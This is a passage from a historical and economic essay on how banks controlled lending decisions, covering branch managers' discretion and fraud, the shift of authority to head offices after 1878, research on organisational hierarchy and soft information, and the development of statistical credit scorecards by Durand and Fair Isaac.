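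There are also more general reasons for caution about these memories. Vik found 27 of his 32 interviewees through the pensioners' organisations of HSBC and Barclays, so he heard mostly from people who had kept up a connection with their old bank. Most interviewees had retired early or lost their jobs in the reorganisations that replaced the old branches, which gave them some reason to remember those branches kindly. Vik warns about hindsight and the influence of the financial crisis. He interviewed no customers, so nobody in his study describes being refused a loan for their own good.

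### Favouritism, fraud and disagreement

Bankers knew that anyone with the power to make exceptions could use it to do favours. In *The Country Banker* (1885), a guide written as letters to a new branch manager, Rae told him to show no religious, political or social bias, and not to lower his charges by a fraction of a farthing for a friend or raise them for an enemy. "There is no respect of persons in banking", Rae wrote, which is close to Weber's later phrase about officials who act without regard for persons.

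The advice was hard to follow because managers learned about customers by spending time with them. One of Vik's interviewees refused to join the Rotary, a club for local business and professional people, after he found that almost all the difficult accounts at his second branch belonged to Rotarians. He thought a manager who got too close to people found it harder to turn them down. His evidence is weak, since Rotarians may have done much of the borrowing in the town. A Barclays manager who defended this kind of local engagement said it had brought in some good business and some bad. Still, several other managers also blamed bad loans on friendship with customers.

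At Horsham, in the Australian colony of Victoria, a bank manager's friendship with a customer led to fraud. The manager of the Colonial Bank's branch played cards for money with the customer, named Gregory, and sometimes borrowed a hundred pounds or so from him. In return, he let Gregory overdraw by £6,000 without security. This account comes from *A Model Bank Manager*, a sarcastic report based on evidence given in the insolvency court, which the Feilding Star, a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted in 1884.

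The two men hid the debt from head office week by week. Gregory overdrew every week, and each Monday night he covered the overdraft by paying in cheques drawn on banks in other towns. The branch counted the cheques as money until the other banks returned them unpaid some days later. By then it was nearly Monday again, and he paid in more. Head office presumably looked at the Monday balances, so the account appeared to be in order for about six months. Gregory was eventually gaoled for passing forged bills.

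Some banks made rules against the habits that led to this sort of trouble. The National Provincial's instructions of 1914 forbade its staff to drink to excess, speculate in securities or gamble in any way. The rule would have covered the card games, but nobody at head office knew about them.

Honest managers could also do harm by disagreeing. The new manager at Tunstall who called in the £100 advance his predecessor had made also wrote that the customer had been a "source of trouble years ago". If that was true, the first manager either didn't know about the trouble or had decided to overlook it. Either manager could have been right about the customer, but as far as the entries show, the customer lost the advance because the branch had changed managers. The sum was below every branch manager's limit that Newton reports for other banks, so head office may well have had no part in either decision.

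Differences in training had a similar effect. A Barclays manager of the 1980s told Vik about an older colleague whom the bank had retired for lending badly. He could read a year-end balance sheet but didn't understand management accounts, the figures a business produces for its own use during the year. Two managers could look at the same company, one with much older information than the other, and both believe they had examined it properly.

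### Written applications and inspectors

As the most routine check, credit analysts at a regional or local head office read and commented on written applications for loans above the manager's limit. A former Barclays analyst told Vik that he took the big cases to the directors, who often told him to write the report and then signed it. So the person who actually checked many loans was an analyst, probably junior to the manager. He could spot missing figures, an optimistic forecast or security that didn't cover the debt, but he could not easily spot a false description of the customer, because he usually had only the manager's word for it.

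He also saw only what the manager sent him. A manager could avoid the check by splitting a loan into several smaller ones for the same household or group of people, each within his own limit. One of Vik's interviewees remembered a man who did this. No rule stopped him from making another loan, so the bank couldn't say he had broken the rules. He got "a slap on the knuckles" and no promotion.

Inside the branch, some managers sent each day's letters and applications round in a folder for the staff to read and initial. One man told Vik he valued this as a way to learn lending. It also let several people see what the manager told head office. A clerk who knew the customer might notice that something was wrong, but to report it he would have had to accuse the manager, who wrote the annual report on him.

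Inspection teams from outside the branch checked its controls, lending and reports. They were well placed to find missing documents, unrecorded loans and neglected procedures. A team that arrived at Horsham on a Thursday and followed up Gregory's cheques should have found the fraud quickly. Inspectors were less likely to catch a bad judgement that was properly documented. They might disagree with the Tunstall manager's opinion of a customer, but they would have needed to know the customer to show that he was wrong. And because they worked for head office, they were little protection against reckless lending by head office itself, which brought down the City of Glasgow Bank in 1878.

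### What Midland added after 1878

That failure led other banks to tighten their procedures. Newton, citing Midland's official history, reports that the bank's directors set up a Bills Committee to take more responsibility for auditing bills, the written promises to pay that traders sold to banks for cash. The directors also began examining lists of overdrawn accounts every quarter, interviewed more customers, visited branches more often and appointed outside advisers.

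A quarterly list could show the directors a debt that kept growing, or too much lending to one customer, but it was much worse at showing short departures from the rules. If a corn merchant goes over his limit for three weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, the chance that the list shows it is a little under one in four. A manager who knows the date of the list and wants to hide an account can reduce that chance to zero, much as the two men at Horsham did every Monday. The list also gives balances without the reasons for them, so the wheat merchant and the card player would look the same on it.

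A director who met the customer could compare him and his premises with the manager's description, and might notice that the manager and the customer were unusually friendly. But he had only an afternoon to judge someone the manager had known for years, and a plausible borrower could impress him too. Directors also had limited time. Newton cites the view that Midland's directors and managers became closely involved with their major customers after 1878, which makes sense if large losses were the main worry. This focus on major customers probably left a man with a £100 overdraft to the judgement of his branch manager.

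American instalment lenders, who made far more loans of similar size, relied more on dividing up the work. In 1957 a vice-president of a bank in Bronxville, New York, described a department in which no section handled a transaction from beginning to end, so each section automatically checked another. This makes a fraud like the one at Horsham difficult unless several people cooperate, but it doesn't improve anyone's judgement. Another banker admitted in 1956 that management really saw only the total of transactions over a period, not the individual loans.

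Some of these lenders had a rough test for excessive caution. According to Poon, some credit managers concluded that the firm was turning away too much good business if the collections department had too little to do. But a quiet department might also mean that the loan officers were very good at choosing borrowers. At best, a manager could learn from the test that the firm was too strict in general, but not which applicants it should have accepted. British branches seem to have had nothing quite like this test.

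### Moving managers and cancelling signatures

As Vik's managers remembered it, banks moved staff between branches and offices largely for training and to fill vacancies. The moves also worked as a check, because a new manager read his predecessor's loans with no reason to defend them. The fraud at Horsham depended on the same man being in charge every Monday, so replacing him, even for a few weeks, could have ended it.

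But when a bank moved a manager, the branch also lost much of what he knew about its customers. The Brighton merchants' freedom to exceed their limit depended on somebody remembering how they had behaved before, and the books recorded only part of that. A new manager also had an incentive to be harsh at first, because the loss on a doubtful loan counted as his predecessor's mistake if he called it in straight away but as his own if he left it for two years. The manager who wrote the Tunstall entry could have been correcting an error or protecting himself.

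The heaviest penalty was to lose the authority to lend. Midland's daily circular of new appointments occasionally announced that somebody had moved "to duties where his signature is no longer required". Everyone knew what this meant, and each announcement was a warning to every manager who read it. The man might go to the coupon office, the stationery department or unclaimed balances in London, which one manager called "the lowest depravity you could hit". Others lost only their chance of promotion or went to a smaller branch. Vik's interviewees were describing what happened to colleagues, and he gives no figures for how often it happened.

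The threat of losing their signature must have discouraged managers from lending recklessly or doing favours for friends. But they usually lost it only after a loan had lost money, so a manager who lent carelessly while property prices were rising could keep his signature for years, and one who lent sensibly just before a slump could lose it. Reputation also mattered more than money in some cases. One HSBC manager said his superiors would criticise him for a loan that went wrong but would think far worse of him for damaging the bank's reputation in the town.

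The penalty also fell almost entirely on managers who lent too freely. Vik lists bad loans and attempts to get round the limits as offences likely to cost a manager his lending authority, but not refusing people who would have repaid. A manager who refused them might earn less for his branch and wait longer for promotion, but he was unlikely to end up in unclaimed balances.

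## What changed when loans were referred to head office?

In the forty years after 1878, English banks moved much of the power to lend from provincial towns to London, using authority limits, standard forms and the post. The heads of small local banks lost the most discretion. They had been able to lend whatever they and their fellow directors thought wise, but after a merger, whoever ran the same office had to ask London. Branch managers lost less, since most already had a limit.

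### The crash of 1878 and the mergers

The City of Glasgow Bank's head office caused its failure in 1878, yet other banks responded by giving their head offices more control. Midland had been fairly informal about the property and shares that borrowers pledged, but Newton reports that by the 1880s it was investigating them thoroughly, as well as examining lists of overdrawn accounts. The historian Judith Wale argues that after 1880 all the major banks collected customers' accounts more formally to make their lending decisions consistent.

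Mergers did more than the crash to move decisions to London. In 1874 only two joint-stock banks had large branch networks, the London & County with 149 offices and the National Provincial with 138. Banks merged 69 times between 1880 and 1894, and the number of joint-stock banks fell from 128 in 1880 to 65 in 1905. By 1918 five banks dominated England and Wales: Barclays, Lloyds, Midland, National Provincial and Westminster.

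Manufacturers had begun to need larger loans than a local bank could make, and buying a bank was a cheap way to acquire branches. The Spectator (1935) later gave much the same explanation and also cited a "race for supremacy" among the banks. These reasons have little to do with whether local bankers lent badly. A bank that had just bought dozens of branches needed some way to control them, and largely for that reason it took discretion away from the people who ran them.

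### Lavington against Holden

The economist Frederick Lavington thought the change had hurt able and honest businessmen who had nothing to pledge as security. In *The English Capital Market* (1921), which Newton quotes, he wrote that banks now lent for shorter periods and against better security. A "more mechanically trained branch manager" had replaced the influential local banker. The manager knew less about the district and needed his general manager's approval for any sizeable loan, so lending depended less on knowing the borrower and more on security.

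Edward Holden, the chairman of Midland, had argued the opposite in 1918 before the Colwyn Committee, which the government had set up to examine bank mergers. He said Midland's system favoured small firms and private customers. He had an interest in saying so, since Midland had grown by buying other banks and the committee could recommend laws against further mergers.

If Lavington was right, Midland should have been less willing to lend without security than the Leicestershire Banking Company, the local bank it bought in 1900. Wale found that 28 per cent of the Leicestershire's overdrafts between 1896 and 1898 rested on the customer's "personal responsibility", meaning that he had pledged nothing. After the merger, Midland lent to just as many customers on those terms. Some industries received fewer overdrafts, but substantial increases in many others more than made up for the decline.

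These figures count against Lavington but do not refute him, for three reasons. Midland kept the Leicestershire's directors on as an advisory committee and gave its former chairman a seat on the London board, so the merged bank could still draw on much of the old local knowledge. Lavington was writing after about eighteen more years of mergers, when Midland was far larger. And Wale's evidence is partly about customers who were already borrowing, while the people Lavington worried about may never have become borrowers.

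The historians Forrest Capie and Michael Collins studied why banks refused loans to industrial firms between the 1860s and 1914. Newton, citing their article, says a customer with a good record at a bank may have got credit more easily than a newcomer. A head office that gave weight to old customers' records could therefore produce figures like Wale's and still turn away promising newcomers. Capie and Collins's estimate of how many overdrafts had no formal security covers 1870 to 1914 as a whole, so it can't show whether lending on trust declined as banks merged.

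Bank chairmen kept answering the charge for years. The Spectator (1927) reported Beaumont Pease of Lloyds defending the banks' treatment of small customers. Two years later, The Spectator (1929) reported Midland's announcement that more than two-fifths of its lending to wholesale and retail traders went to retailers with a single place of business, whose loans averaged £880. That was far below the £2,000 at which Midland's board had stepped in at the turn of the century. So Midland did lend to small shops, but the average doesn't include the shopkeepers it refused.

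Lavington and Holden may both have been partly right. *Bank Organization and Loan Contracting in Small Business Financing* (Bellucci, Borisov and Zazzaro, 2016) reviews American research on this question. Strahan and Weston found that larger banks lent more to small firms in total, but that beyond a certain size these loans made up a smaller share of a bank's assets. Berger and Udell, who studied more than 900,000 loans, found that larger banks charged small borrowers lower rates and asked them for collateral less often, but lent them less. On that evidence, Lavington was right that some small borrowers would lose out, but probably wrong that the big banks would demand more security from the rest.

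### Formal and real authority

Economists have since explained why it might matter who makes the final decision, even if everyone in the bank is competent. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about a case will usually approve what a well-informed subordinate recommends, because she might do worse by choosing for herself. The subordinate then has real authority, though the superior keeps formal authority. The Barclays directors who told an analyst to write the report and then signed it had given him a good deal of real authority.

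Their model is easiest to follow with invented numbers. A bank has funds for one loan in a town, and there are several candidates, some of them disastrous. The best loan for the bank would earn it 100. The branch manager has his own favourite, perhaps because it would raise his standing locally, and that loan would earn the bank 80 on average. Head office investigates and learns the truth with probability *E*, and the manager learns it with probability *e*. If head office knows the facts, it picks the best loan. If it doesn't but the manager does, it approves his favourite. If neither knows, the bank makes no loan. Before counting the cost of anyone's effort, the bank can expect to earn:

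100*E* + 80(1 − *E*)*e*

Suppose head office learns the truth 60 per cent of the time and the manager 50 per cent of the time. The bank can expect 60 + 16 = 76. But the manager's work affects the outcome only in the 40 per cent of cases in which head office knows nothing, so he has little reason to investigate. If head office cuts its own rate to 20 per cent, his work matters in 80 per cent of cases. If this leads him to raise his rate to 90 per cent, the bank can expect 20 + 57.6 = 77.6, slightly more than before and with much less checking by head office. If he stays at 50 per cent, the bank can expect only 52.

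So the case for leaving the manager alone depends on how strongly he responds, which cannot be determined from the theory. Aghion and Tirole describe a choice between the subordinate's initiative and the superior's control. They also list conditions that give a subordinate more real authority without changing the formal rules, such as an overloaded superior or an urgent decision. A superior with formal authority may also hear less from her subordinate, because if their aims differ enough, he will worry that she will use what he tells her to overrule him.

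Stein's *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2000, final version 2002) adds the distinction between hard and soft information. Stein imagines a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, who runs his own small bank and can count on having money to lend. The officer has two units of money and two applicants, each equally likely to be good or bad. A good borrower returns 10 on one unit or 18 on two, and a bad one returns 4 on one unit. If the officer knows nothing about the applicants, he gives each one unit and can expect a total return of 14. If he finds out whether each one is good or bad, he can put both units into a good borrower when the other is bad, which raises his expected return to 16. He does some research because of this gain of 2.

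If the loan officer works for a large bank, he may study his applicants only for head office to decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and cut his funds. What he learned is then useless because he has nothing to lend. Reporting that his applicants are excellent won't help, because every loan officer wants more money and would say the same. He can foresee this, so he does less research.

The argument reverses when information is hard. If an officer can prove that his applicants are good, for example with tax returns, he can get a larger budget by doing research, and he may do more of it than he would in his own bank. Stein therefore expects large banks to do well with mortgages and badly with small firms that depend on the lender's impression of the owner. Aghion and Tirole's model gives no reason to expect that difference. Stein also predicts that officers in large banks will write too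 many reports, because a report can turn some of what they know into hard information and so help them get more money to lend.

Local control also has a drawback in Stein's model, because a bank that guarantees funds to Little Rock can't move them to Tulsa when Tulsa has better borrowers. Wale thought the Leicestershire's customers had benefited from a bank's ability to move funds in this way, since they had joined one with a better flow of deposits to lend.

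### Testing the theory inside banks

Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, examined the credit files of all 424 corporate borrowers at a multinational bank's Argentine operation in 1998. A loan officer prepared each file, which contained objective information, mostly ratios from audited accounts, and the officer's own grades from 1 to 7 for things like the quality of the firm's management. The bank had five levels of approval. Loan officers approved about 27 per cent of the loans themselves, and the rest went to one of the four levels above. The credit manual set the level using facts such as the size of the request, before the officer collected his information.

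Liberti and Mian could therefore compare files that the same officer had prepared but different people had approved. At the upper three levels, the size of the loan depended more on the firm's accounts and less on the officer's grades. An improvement of one hundredth of a standard deviation (a unit for how widely a group varies) in a firm's accounts raised its credit limit by about 0.8 per cent more at the upper levels than at the lower ones. The same improvement in the officer's grades raised it by about 0.7 per cent less at the upper levels.

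The change came abruptly between the second and third levels. Second-level approvers always worked in the loan officer's own branch, and those at the top two levels never did. At the third level, somebody in the officer's branch approved 17 of the 54 loans and somebody elsewhere approved the other 37. Only the approvers who worked elsewhere discounted the officers' grades. This suggests that an approver's rank mattered less than whether the approver and the officer saw each other at work. Grades from officers with seven or more years at the bank also lost less influence at higher levels.

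The grades counted about as much when a colleague in the branch decided on the loan as when the officer approved it himself. An officer approving his own loans might choose grades to match an amount he had already decided on, but that can't fully explain why the grades look influential.

Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between loans approved at high and low levels of the bank. They treat this result cautiously because Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, and defaults were then a poor guide to the quality of the original decisions. The borrowers were also large firms with audited accounts. If soft information matters most for small borrowers, a bank's small customers would be a better place to look for the harm from referral.

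In *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, Skrastins and Vig (2019) studied a state-owned Indian bank with about 2,000 branches from 1999 to early 2006. If a branch's loans and deposits stayed above a fixed threshold for two years, the bank upgraded it, adding a more senior manager and an extra layer of management. A branch that stayed below the threshold lost a layer. Skrastins and Vig compared the roughly 500 branches that changed in this way with branches that did not.

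The study counted only loans below 500,000 rupees (about $11,000) to first-time individual borrowers. A junior manager could approve these loans both before and after an upgrade, but after it a superior in the same building could overrule him.

With an extra layer, a branch's new lending of this kind fell by 9.9 per cent and its number of new borrowers by 4.5 per cent. The share of borrowers at least 60 days late within a year rose by about one percentage point, against an average of 5 per cent. The annual return on the money lent fell by about one percentage point, against an average of 7 per cent. Loan sizes also became more alike, as one would expect if managers knew less about how borrowers differed.

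This is the strongest evidence for the theory, because it compares similar small loans at the same branches before and after a change that followed a fixed rule. Lending showed no sign of falling before the upgrades. But Skrastins and Vig could not observe what the managers knew, so they infer the loss of information from the results. An upgraded branch could also approve larger loans and made more of them, so its staff may have paid less attention to small ones. The gains on large loans did not make up for the losses on small ones within the branch, but they may have across the whole bank, since upgrades freed time at the regional offices.

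The damage was much smaller in states where more people reported paying bribes for banking services. When head office reviews loans, the bank loses some local knowledge everywhere, but where managers take bribes for loans, the review also prevents some of the bribery.

### Writing for a distant reader

Loan officers also change what they put in the file. Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016), in *Hardening Soft Information*, studied 550 loan applications from fairly large companies to a European bank in 2011 and 2012. The bank's software rated each company from its accounts and credit records. The loan officer could then change the rating by answering a standard questionnaire on matters such as management and strategy, which the software turned into points, or by overriding the rating and giving written reasons. The questionnaire answers needed no approval. A unit at headquarters had to approve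 any override that improved a rating, while one that worsened it took effect automatically.

Filomeni and colleagues estimated how often officers used each method at different distances between their branch and headquarters. In the table, the near branch is closer to headquarters than 90% of the sample, and the far branch is farther away than 90%.

| Chance that the officer... | Near branch | Far branch |
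|---|---|---|
| Changed the rating through the questionnaire | 21.5% | 47.6% |
| Improved the rating through the questionnaire | 1.5% | 17% |
| Overrode the rating with written reasons | 24.2% | 4.9% |

Distance from headquarters had no clear effect on how often officers changed ratings overall, but it affected which method they used. Distant officers preferred the one that headquarters did not check and made fewer recorded overrides. The files recorded only overrides that took effect, so headquarters may have rejected more proposals from distant officers. But these officers also made fewer overrides that worsened a rating, which needed no approval, so rejections cannot explain the whole gap.

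Liberti and Mian had doubted that officers distorted their grades much, because an officer who wants promotion needs a reputation for accuracy. But the European officers could easily distort a rating, because they could try several sets of answers and see the result of each before saving one. Some of them may have had good news about a company that its accounts did not show. It is hard to see, though, why companies that borrow far from headquarters would be so much stronger than their accounts show.

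Approvers seem to have had doubts about the ratings. When two companies had the same final rating, the one whose loan officer worked farther from the approver received less credit, even though the rating was supposed to include everything the officer knew.

### The reviewer and the file

Suppose a manager refers the £1,500 overdraft for Mr Dale, the bootmaker, and writes that he is steady and that his machines would fetch £900. A reviewer in London can compare the £900 with other valuations but cannot do the same with "steady", so he sensibly gives it little weight. After a few such cases the manager stops writing such comments, or stops finding out whether they are true. He may also learn to raise the valuation to reflect his good opinion of a borrower, because the reviewer will take a valuation into account. The reviewer then learns less from files that look more factual, even though nobody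 has broken a rule.

Filomeni and colleagues cite a study of a large American bank by Agarwal and Hauswald, who found that officers far from headquarters were more likely to write detailed notes if they had real authority over the loan. The European officers, whose notes went to headquarters for approval, wrote fewer. Filomeni and colleagues also cite research on a Chinese bank by Qian and colleagues, who found that internal ratings predicted default better when the loan officer and the branch president had worked together for longer. A reviewer who knows the writer can learn something from a word like "steady", so a bank that wants good reviews has a reason to keep the same people working together. This conflicts with the practice of moving staff around to catch fraud.

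Branch heads at the Indian bank decided whether to reject a large application or send it on, so reviewers there, like Patterson's superintendents, received only the ones a branch wanted to approve. A branch took about ten days to decide a loan itself. Applications to a higher office went by post and took two months to be answered, so a trader who needed stock for the coming season might have been better off with a quick refusal.

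## How did the scorecard move decisions away from the loan officer?

Lenders who adopted scorecards stopped asking branch managers for descriptions like "steady", which a reviewer in London could do little with, and asked for facts, such as how long an applicant had held his job. They fixed in advance how many points each answer earned, so the person who met the applicant had almost nothing to weigh. Other people still had to choose the questions, decide which old loans counted as failures and set the pass mark, but they rarely met an applicant.

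### Points before statistics

Some American firms scored applicants before any company sold scorecards. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, reports that retailers, mail-order houses and lenders began doing so independently, perhaps as early as the 1940s. Histories of Spiegel, a Chicago mail-order company, date the start of its system anywhere from the 1930s to the 1950s. Poon says only that a manual system designed by Henry Wells was in place in the 1950s, which doesn't settle when it began. Teams of women ran it with boxes of punch cards and 42-pound calculators.

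One common explanation for scoring systems is that the Second World War draft took experienced loan officers, and lenders needed something to guide their replacements. Poon thinks lenders left to themselves would almost certainly have written rules instead of using statistics. A firm can give ten points for a long-held job because its best credit man thinks long-held jobs matter, but to set the points statistically, it has to look up how borrowers with long-held jobs repaid.

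At least one large lender had the records to compare risk across groups of borrowers. Household Finance, a personal loan company, gave the economist David Durand figures on about two million loans from 1934 to 1937. Durand's *Findings of Risk Factor Studies* (1941) reports that borrowers earning $50 a month or less accounted for 0.7 per cent of the loans but 1.6 per cent of those the company wrote off.

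### Durand's good and bad loans

Durand worked for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research institute. Most scholars treat his 1941 book on instalment loans as the first known use of statistical methods to select borrowers. For the book, 37 lenders supplied details of about 7,200 loans (Durand 1941, *Scope and Purpose of the Study*). Durand also asked 126 bankers which facts about an applicant, apart from income, they considered important. They put most weight on stable employment, past payment record, and character and reputation. Hardly any mentioned how long the applicant had lived at his address.

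Durand asked each lender for roughly equal numbers of good and bad loans. Only a few loans in a hundred go bad, so an ordinary sample of 200 might contain ten bad ones, too few to study. Equal samples can show how bad borrowers differ from good ones, though not how common bad loans are. *How Risks Can Be Studied* (Durand, 1941) illustrates the method with 100 good and 100 bad loans from a New England bank.

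| Years in present occupation | Share of good loans | Share of bad loans | Bad share divided by good share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 22.2% | 30.0% | 1.4 |
| 3 to 6 | 19.2% | 30.0% | 1.6 |
| 6 to 10 | 13.1% | 18.0% | 1.4 |
| 10 or more | 45.5% | 22.0% | 0.5 |

Borrowers with under ten years in their occupation took 78 per cent of the bad loans and 54.5 per cent of the good ones. Durand called the difference between these two figures, 23.5, the "efficiency index". The index runs from 0, for no separation between good and bad borrowers, to 100, for perfect separation. Although 23.5 was high for his study, no sensible bank would refuse everyone with under ten years in a job, because it would lose more than half of its good customers.

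Long employment was associated with good repayment in 22 of the 23 samples that Durand could check. Having a bank account predicted repayment about as well. Length of residence, which the bankers had ignored, also mattered. Surprisingly, income had almost no relation to repayment in most of the cash-loan samples.

Durand's samples contained almost no people with very low incomes or people who wanted to borrow far too much, because lenders had already turned them away. He could infer only that giving income even more weight would help little, and he did not conclude that lenders should ignore it. His figures compared only borrowers whom loan officers had chosen, so they could not show what would happen if the officers stopped choosing.

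### What the formula could not replace

Durand also used formulas that combined several facts about each borrower into a rating. Under one formula, the lowest class made up four times as large a share of the bad loans as of the good ones. His example of a low-rated borrower was a young mechanic who had been in his job and his home for less than three years and had no bank account, life insurance or real estate.

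*Appraisal of Results* (Durand, 1941) uses illustrative figures to show that a lender can gain nothing by refusing the mechanic. Suppose that out of every $100 of income, a lender spends $15 on chasing late payers and covering losses, spends $60 on other costs, and keeps $25 as profit. If chasing and losses cost four times as much for borrowers like the mechanic, they come to $60. With the other costs, that makes $120, so the lender loses $20. But if a third of the other costs are overheads that it has to pay anyway, such as the cost of investigating applicants, it also loses $20 by refusing him.

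Durand did not expect his formulas to replace the loan officer. Durand (1941), in *Summary of Findings*, gave three reasons why they were of limited practical use:

- He had no data on moral character or past payment record, which lenders considered very important.
- All his loans had already passed a lender's selection, so a formula could only pick out more people to refuse after the officer had finished.
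- Only trained mathematicians could understand how the formulas worked.

He thought a better formula might be possible if somebody could collect the missing information. A lender that wanted to lend to more people would have to make experimental loans to applicants it normally refused, and accept some losses.

### Fair Isaac's first customer

Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded their company in California in 1956, after leaving the Stanford Research Institute. Their field was operations research, which began in the military and uses scientific methods to help people who run large operations make decisions. Their first scientific employee, Earl Follett, had already worked on choosing borrowers statistically and brought the idea to the company. The company wrote to fifty of the largest consumer lenders, and one replied, a subsidiary of American Investment, the fourth-largest consumer finance company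 in the country.

By 1958 Fair Isaac had made two scorecards for American Investment, one for the St Louis area and another for Louisiana, where it thought borrowers differed enough to need their own. By 1969 it had made seven regional cards, covering about 800 offices.

Fair Isaac largely solved Durand's third problem by doing the mathematics in California and giving clerks a printed table, so they only had to add. The second problem remained, because Fair Isaac also worked from loans that somebody had already approved. Poon describes the company as giving a lender a summary of its own past experience. When a lender with no past loans asked for a card, Fair Isaac told it to lend by some other method first and come back later. Loan officers therefore had to use their judgement for some years before a card could replace it.

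### How the company made a card

To make a card, Fair Isaac's analysts first chose a few of the lender's offices that its managers considered typical. They then travelled there to photograph old accounts page by page. In July 1974 Larry Rosenberger, who later became chief executive, spent ten days photographing ledger cards in small towns and suburbs from Pennsylvania to Indiana. (The customer was Spiegel, which had designed its own system a generation earlier.)

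For each account, the analysts needed to know what the lender knew when the customer applied and how the loan turned out. Lenders disagreed about what counted as a bad loan. Suppose a man misses his March payment, pays double in April and then finishes on time. A lender that counts any missed payment as bad will class his loan as bad, while one that waits for three months without payment will not. The definition affected every later applicant, because analysts built the scorecard from the application answers that separated good loans from bad ones. Choosing a definition was partly a judgement about which customers a lender wanted, and the lender and the analyst now made that judgement once for all applicants.

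The photographs went to women in Marin County, north of San Francisco, who turned them into numerical codes at home, following thick binders of rules. By the late 1960s about two hundred women were doing this work for Fair Isaac. It paid them from seven cents a file and expected at least ten files an hour, so a woman working at the minimum pace and the lowest rate earned 70 cents an hour. Some of the photographs were barely legible, and every lender kept its records differently. One coder remembered having to work out from the ledger entries that a man had been thirty days late three times, because this was never written "in nice English".

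A second woman checked each coder's work and could catch slips. But if the binder was wrong about how to read a lender's records, both women would probably make the same mistake. Bill Fair later wrote that the company had "very little idea of the sensitivity of the results to error". The coders never chose borrowers, but how they read a man's odd ledger partly determined whether it counted for or against people like him.

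The analysts then tested many facts to find the combination that best separated good loans from bad. They kept whatever worked, without needing a theory of why people default. They also gave up some statistical accuracy to keep the card short and simple. Clerks could add in front of a customer but had trouble multiplying, and they made fewer mistakes with only ten or twelve questions.

### The applicant at 215

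Poon reproduces a sample scorecard from Fair Isaac's 1977 customer newsletter. In the table below, an invented applicant, Mr Reed, answers its eight questions. A credit bureau is a company that collects lenders' reports on how people repay, and an inquiry is a lender's request to see somebody's file.

| Question | Mr Reed's answer | Points | Range on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years on the job | 5 | 38 | 30 to 52 |
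| Finance company loans | None listed | 22 | 0 to 22 |
| Department store accounts | None listed | 10 | 10 to 26 |
| Years at address | 5 | 38 | 30 to 42 |
| Bank account | Checking and savings | 34 | 10 to 34 |
| Total income | $800 a month | 47 | 30 to 59 |
| Worst credit bureau rating | None | 16 | −40 to 16 |
| Inquiries in the last six months | None | 10 | −10 to 10 |
| **Total** | | **215** | **60 to 261** |

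The lender needs to know what a score of 215 means. On Fair Isaac's scales, every 20 points commonly doubled the odds of repayment. On one scale from the 1970s, a score of 200 to 219 meant ten good loans for every bad one, 220 to 239 meant twenty, and 280 or more could mean 160. The sample card has a maximum score of 261, so that scale must belong to a different card, but suppose Mr Reed's lender uses it.

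Suppose also that the lender earns $50 on a good loan and loses $1,000 on a bad one. At odds of 20 to 1, the lender breaks even, because twenty good loans earn enough to cover the loss on one bad loan. It therefore sets the cut-off at 220 and refuses Mr Reed.

The scale gives odds for bands of scores, but if the odds rise smoothly within a band, those at 215 are:

10 × 2^(15/20) ≈ 16.8 to 1

Of 178 people with Mr Reed's score, about 168 would repay and earn the lender $8,400, and ten would default and cost it $10,000. The lender would lose $1,600, or about $9 a person. On these figures the refusal is correct, although roughly 94 out of 100 people like Mr Reed would have repaid. If the lender assigned the same 10 to 1 odds of repayment to everyone scoring from 200 to 219, it would expect to lose about $45 on him and would not see how close his case was.

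A department store account would have earned Mr Reed five more points, enough to pass with exactly 220. Fair Isaac advised lenders not to reveal the points for each answer in case applicants changed their replies, but the clerk who added up the points could see them. A clerk who liked Mr Reed could ask again whether he had ever had a store account, or write one in. Like the clerk who recorded Mrs Hall's takings, the clerk could control the result by choosing what went on the form.

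Head office could change the result more openly. If it lowered its estimate of the loss on a bad loan to $500, the lender would break even at odds of 10 to 1, and the cut-off would fall to 200. Mr Reed would then get his loan on the same application, and the lender would expect to make about $19 on it.

### Control from head office

In operations research, the client was a commander or an executive with a decision to make. Poon argues that Fair Isaac likewise meant its scorecard to give credit executives control over lending, rather than to replace clerks. Clerks went on asking much the same questions and now calculated the scores as well.

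Before scoring, an executive could tell his offices to lend more or to cut losses, but each loan officer decided what that meant for the person in front of him. With a scorecard, the executive could lower the cut-off from 220 to 210, and every office that followed it would accept the same extra applicants. He could also warn the collections department roughly what to expect, since the odds at 210 are about 14 to 1. Fair Isaac suggested two ways to set the first cut-off. A lender could make as many loans as before with fewer defaults, or make more loans with the same rate of default. Once the executive had chosen a policy, the loan officer had no decision to make if the lender followed the card strictly.

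The card also narrowed what counted as the lending decision. In 1955 F. J. Cowan, a Salt Lake City banker, told a conference that lending was open to scientific analysis, and his analysis included the purpose of the loan and whether the borrower had long enough to repay it. Fair Isaac's card used the applicant's answers and sometimes a credit report, but not the terms of the loan or what the lender did afterwards.

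Fair Isaac made each card from one lender's files, so the odds indirectly reflected how that lender treated its customers. A firm that telephoned late payers politely might be repaid by people who ignored another firm's stern letters. The same person could therefore have different odds at different lenders, and Poon says that the risk belonged to the application rather than the applicant. This also means a lender could make its own card less accurate by changing how it collected debts.

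Poon supports her argument with early textbooks, handbooks for credit managers and interviews with former Fair Isaac employees. These sources are good evidence of what the company wanted to sell, but weaker evidence of why lenders bought it. Some lenders clearly wanted to save money. The 1965 *Credit Management Handbook* recommended routines that junior staff could follow, so that experienced credit men could concentrate on difficult cases. In Poon's earlier paper, a former analyst recalled that the cards let lenders skip the credit report when an applicant's other answers had already earned enough points. Reports cost two or three dollars, and the savings sometimes paid the cost of developing a card, about $32,000. That would take between 11,000 and 16,000 skipped reports, a plausible number for a large lender. A lender could want both control and savings, and either was a reason to leave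 less to its loan officers.

### Why credit managers held back

Lenders were slow to adopt statistical scoring. Forty-nine of the fifty firms Fair Isaac wrote to did not answer. In the mid-1960s, *Measuring Risk on Consumer Instalment Credit* noted that people widely recognised the advantages of statistical grading but had made relatively little use of it.

Durand had predicted more than twenty years earlier that lenders might accept that research would improve their decisions and still think it cost more than it saved. They might feel that two decades of instalment lending had taught them to spot the impossible cases and collect from everybody else, and so prefer to "trust their own judgment". Durand thought this view was probably extreme, because most large lenders already did some research. But his own figures partly supported it. Even the worst class under his formula roughly broke even,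 so a credit manager who read the book carefully could reasonably have decided to do nothing.

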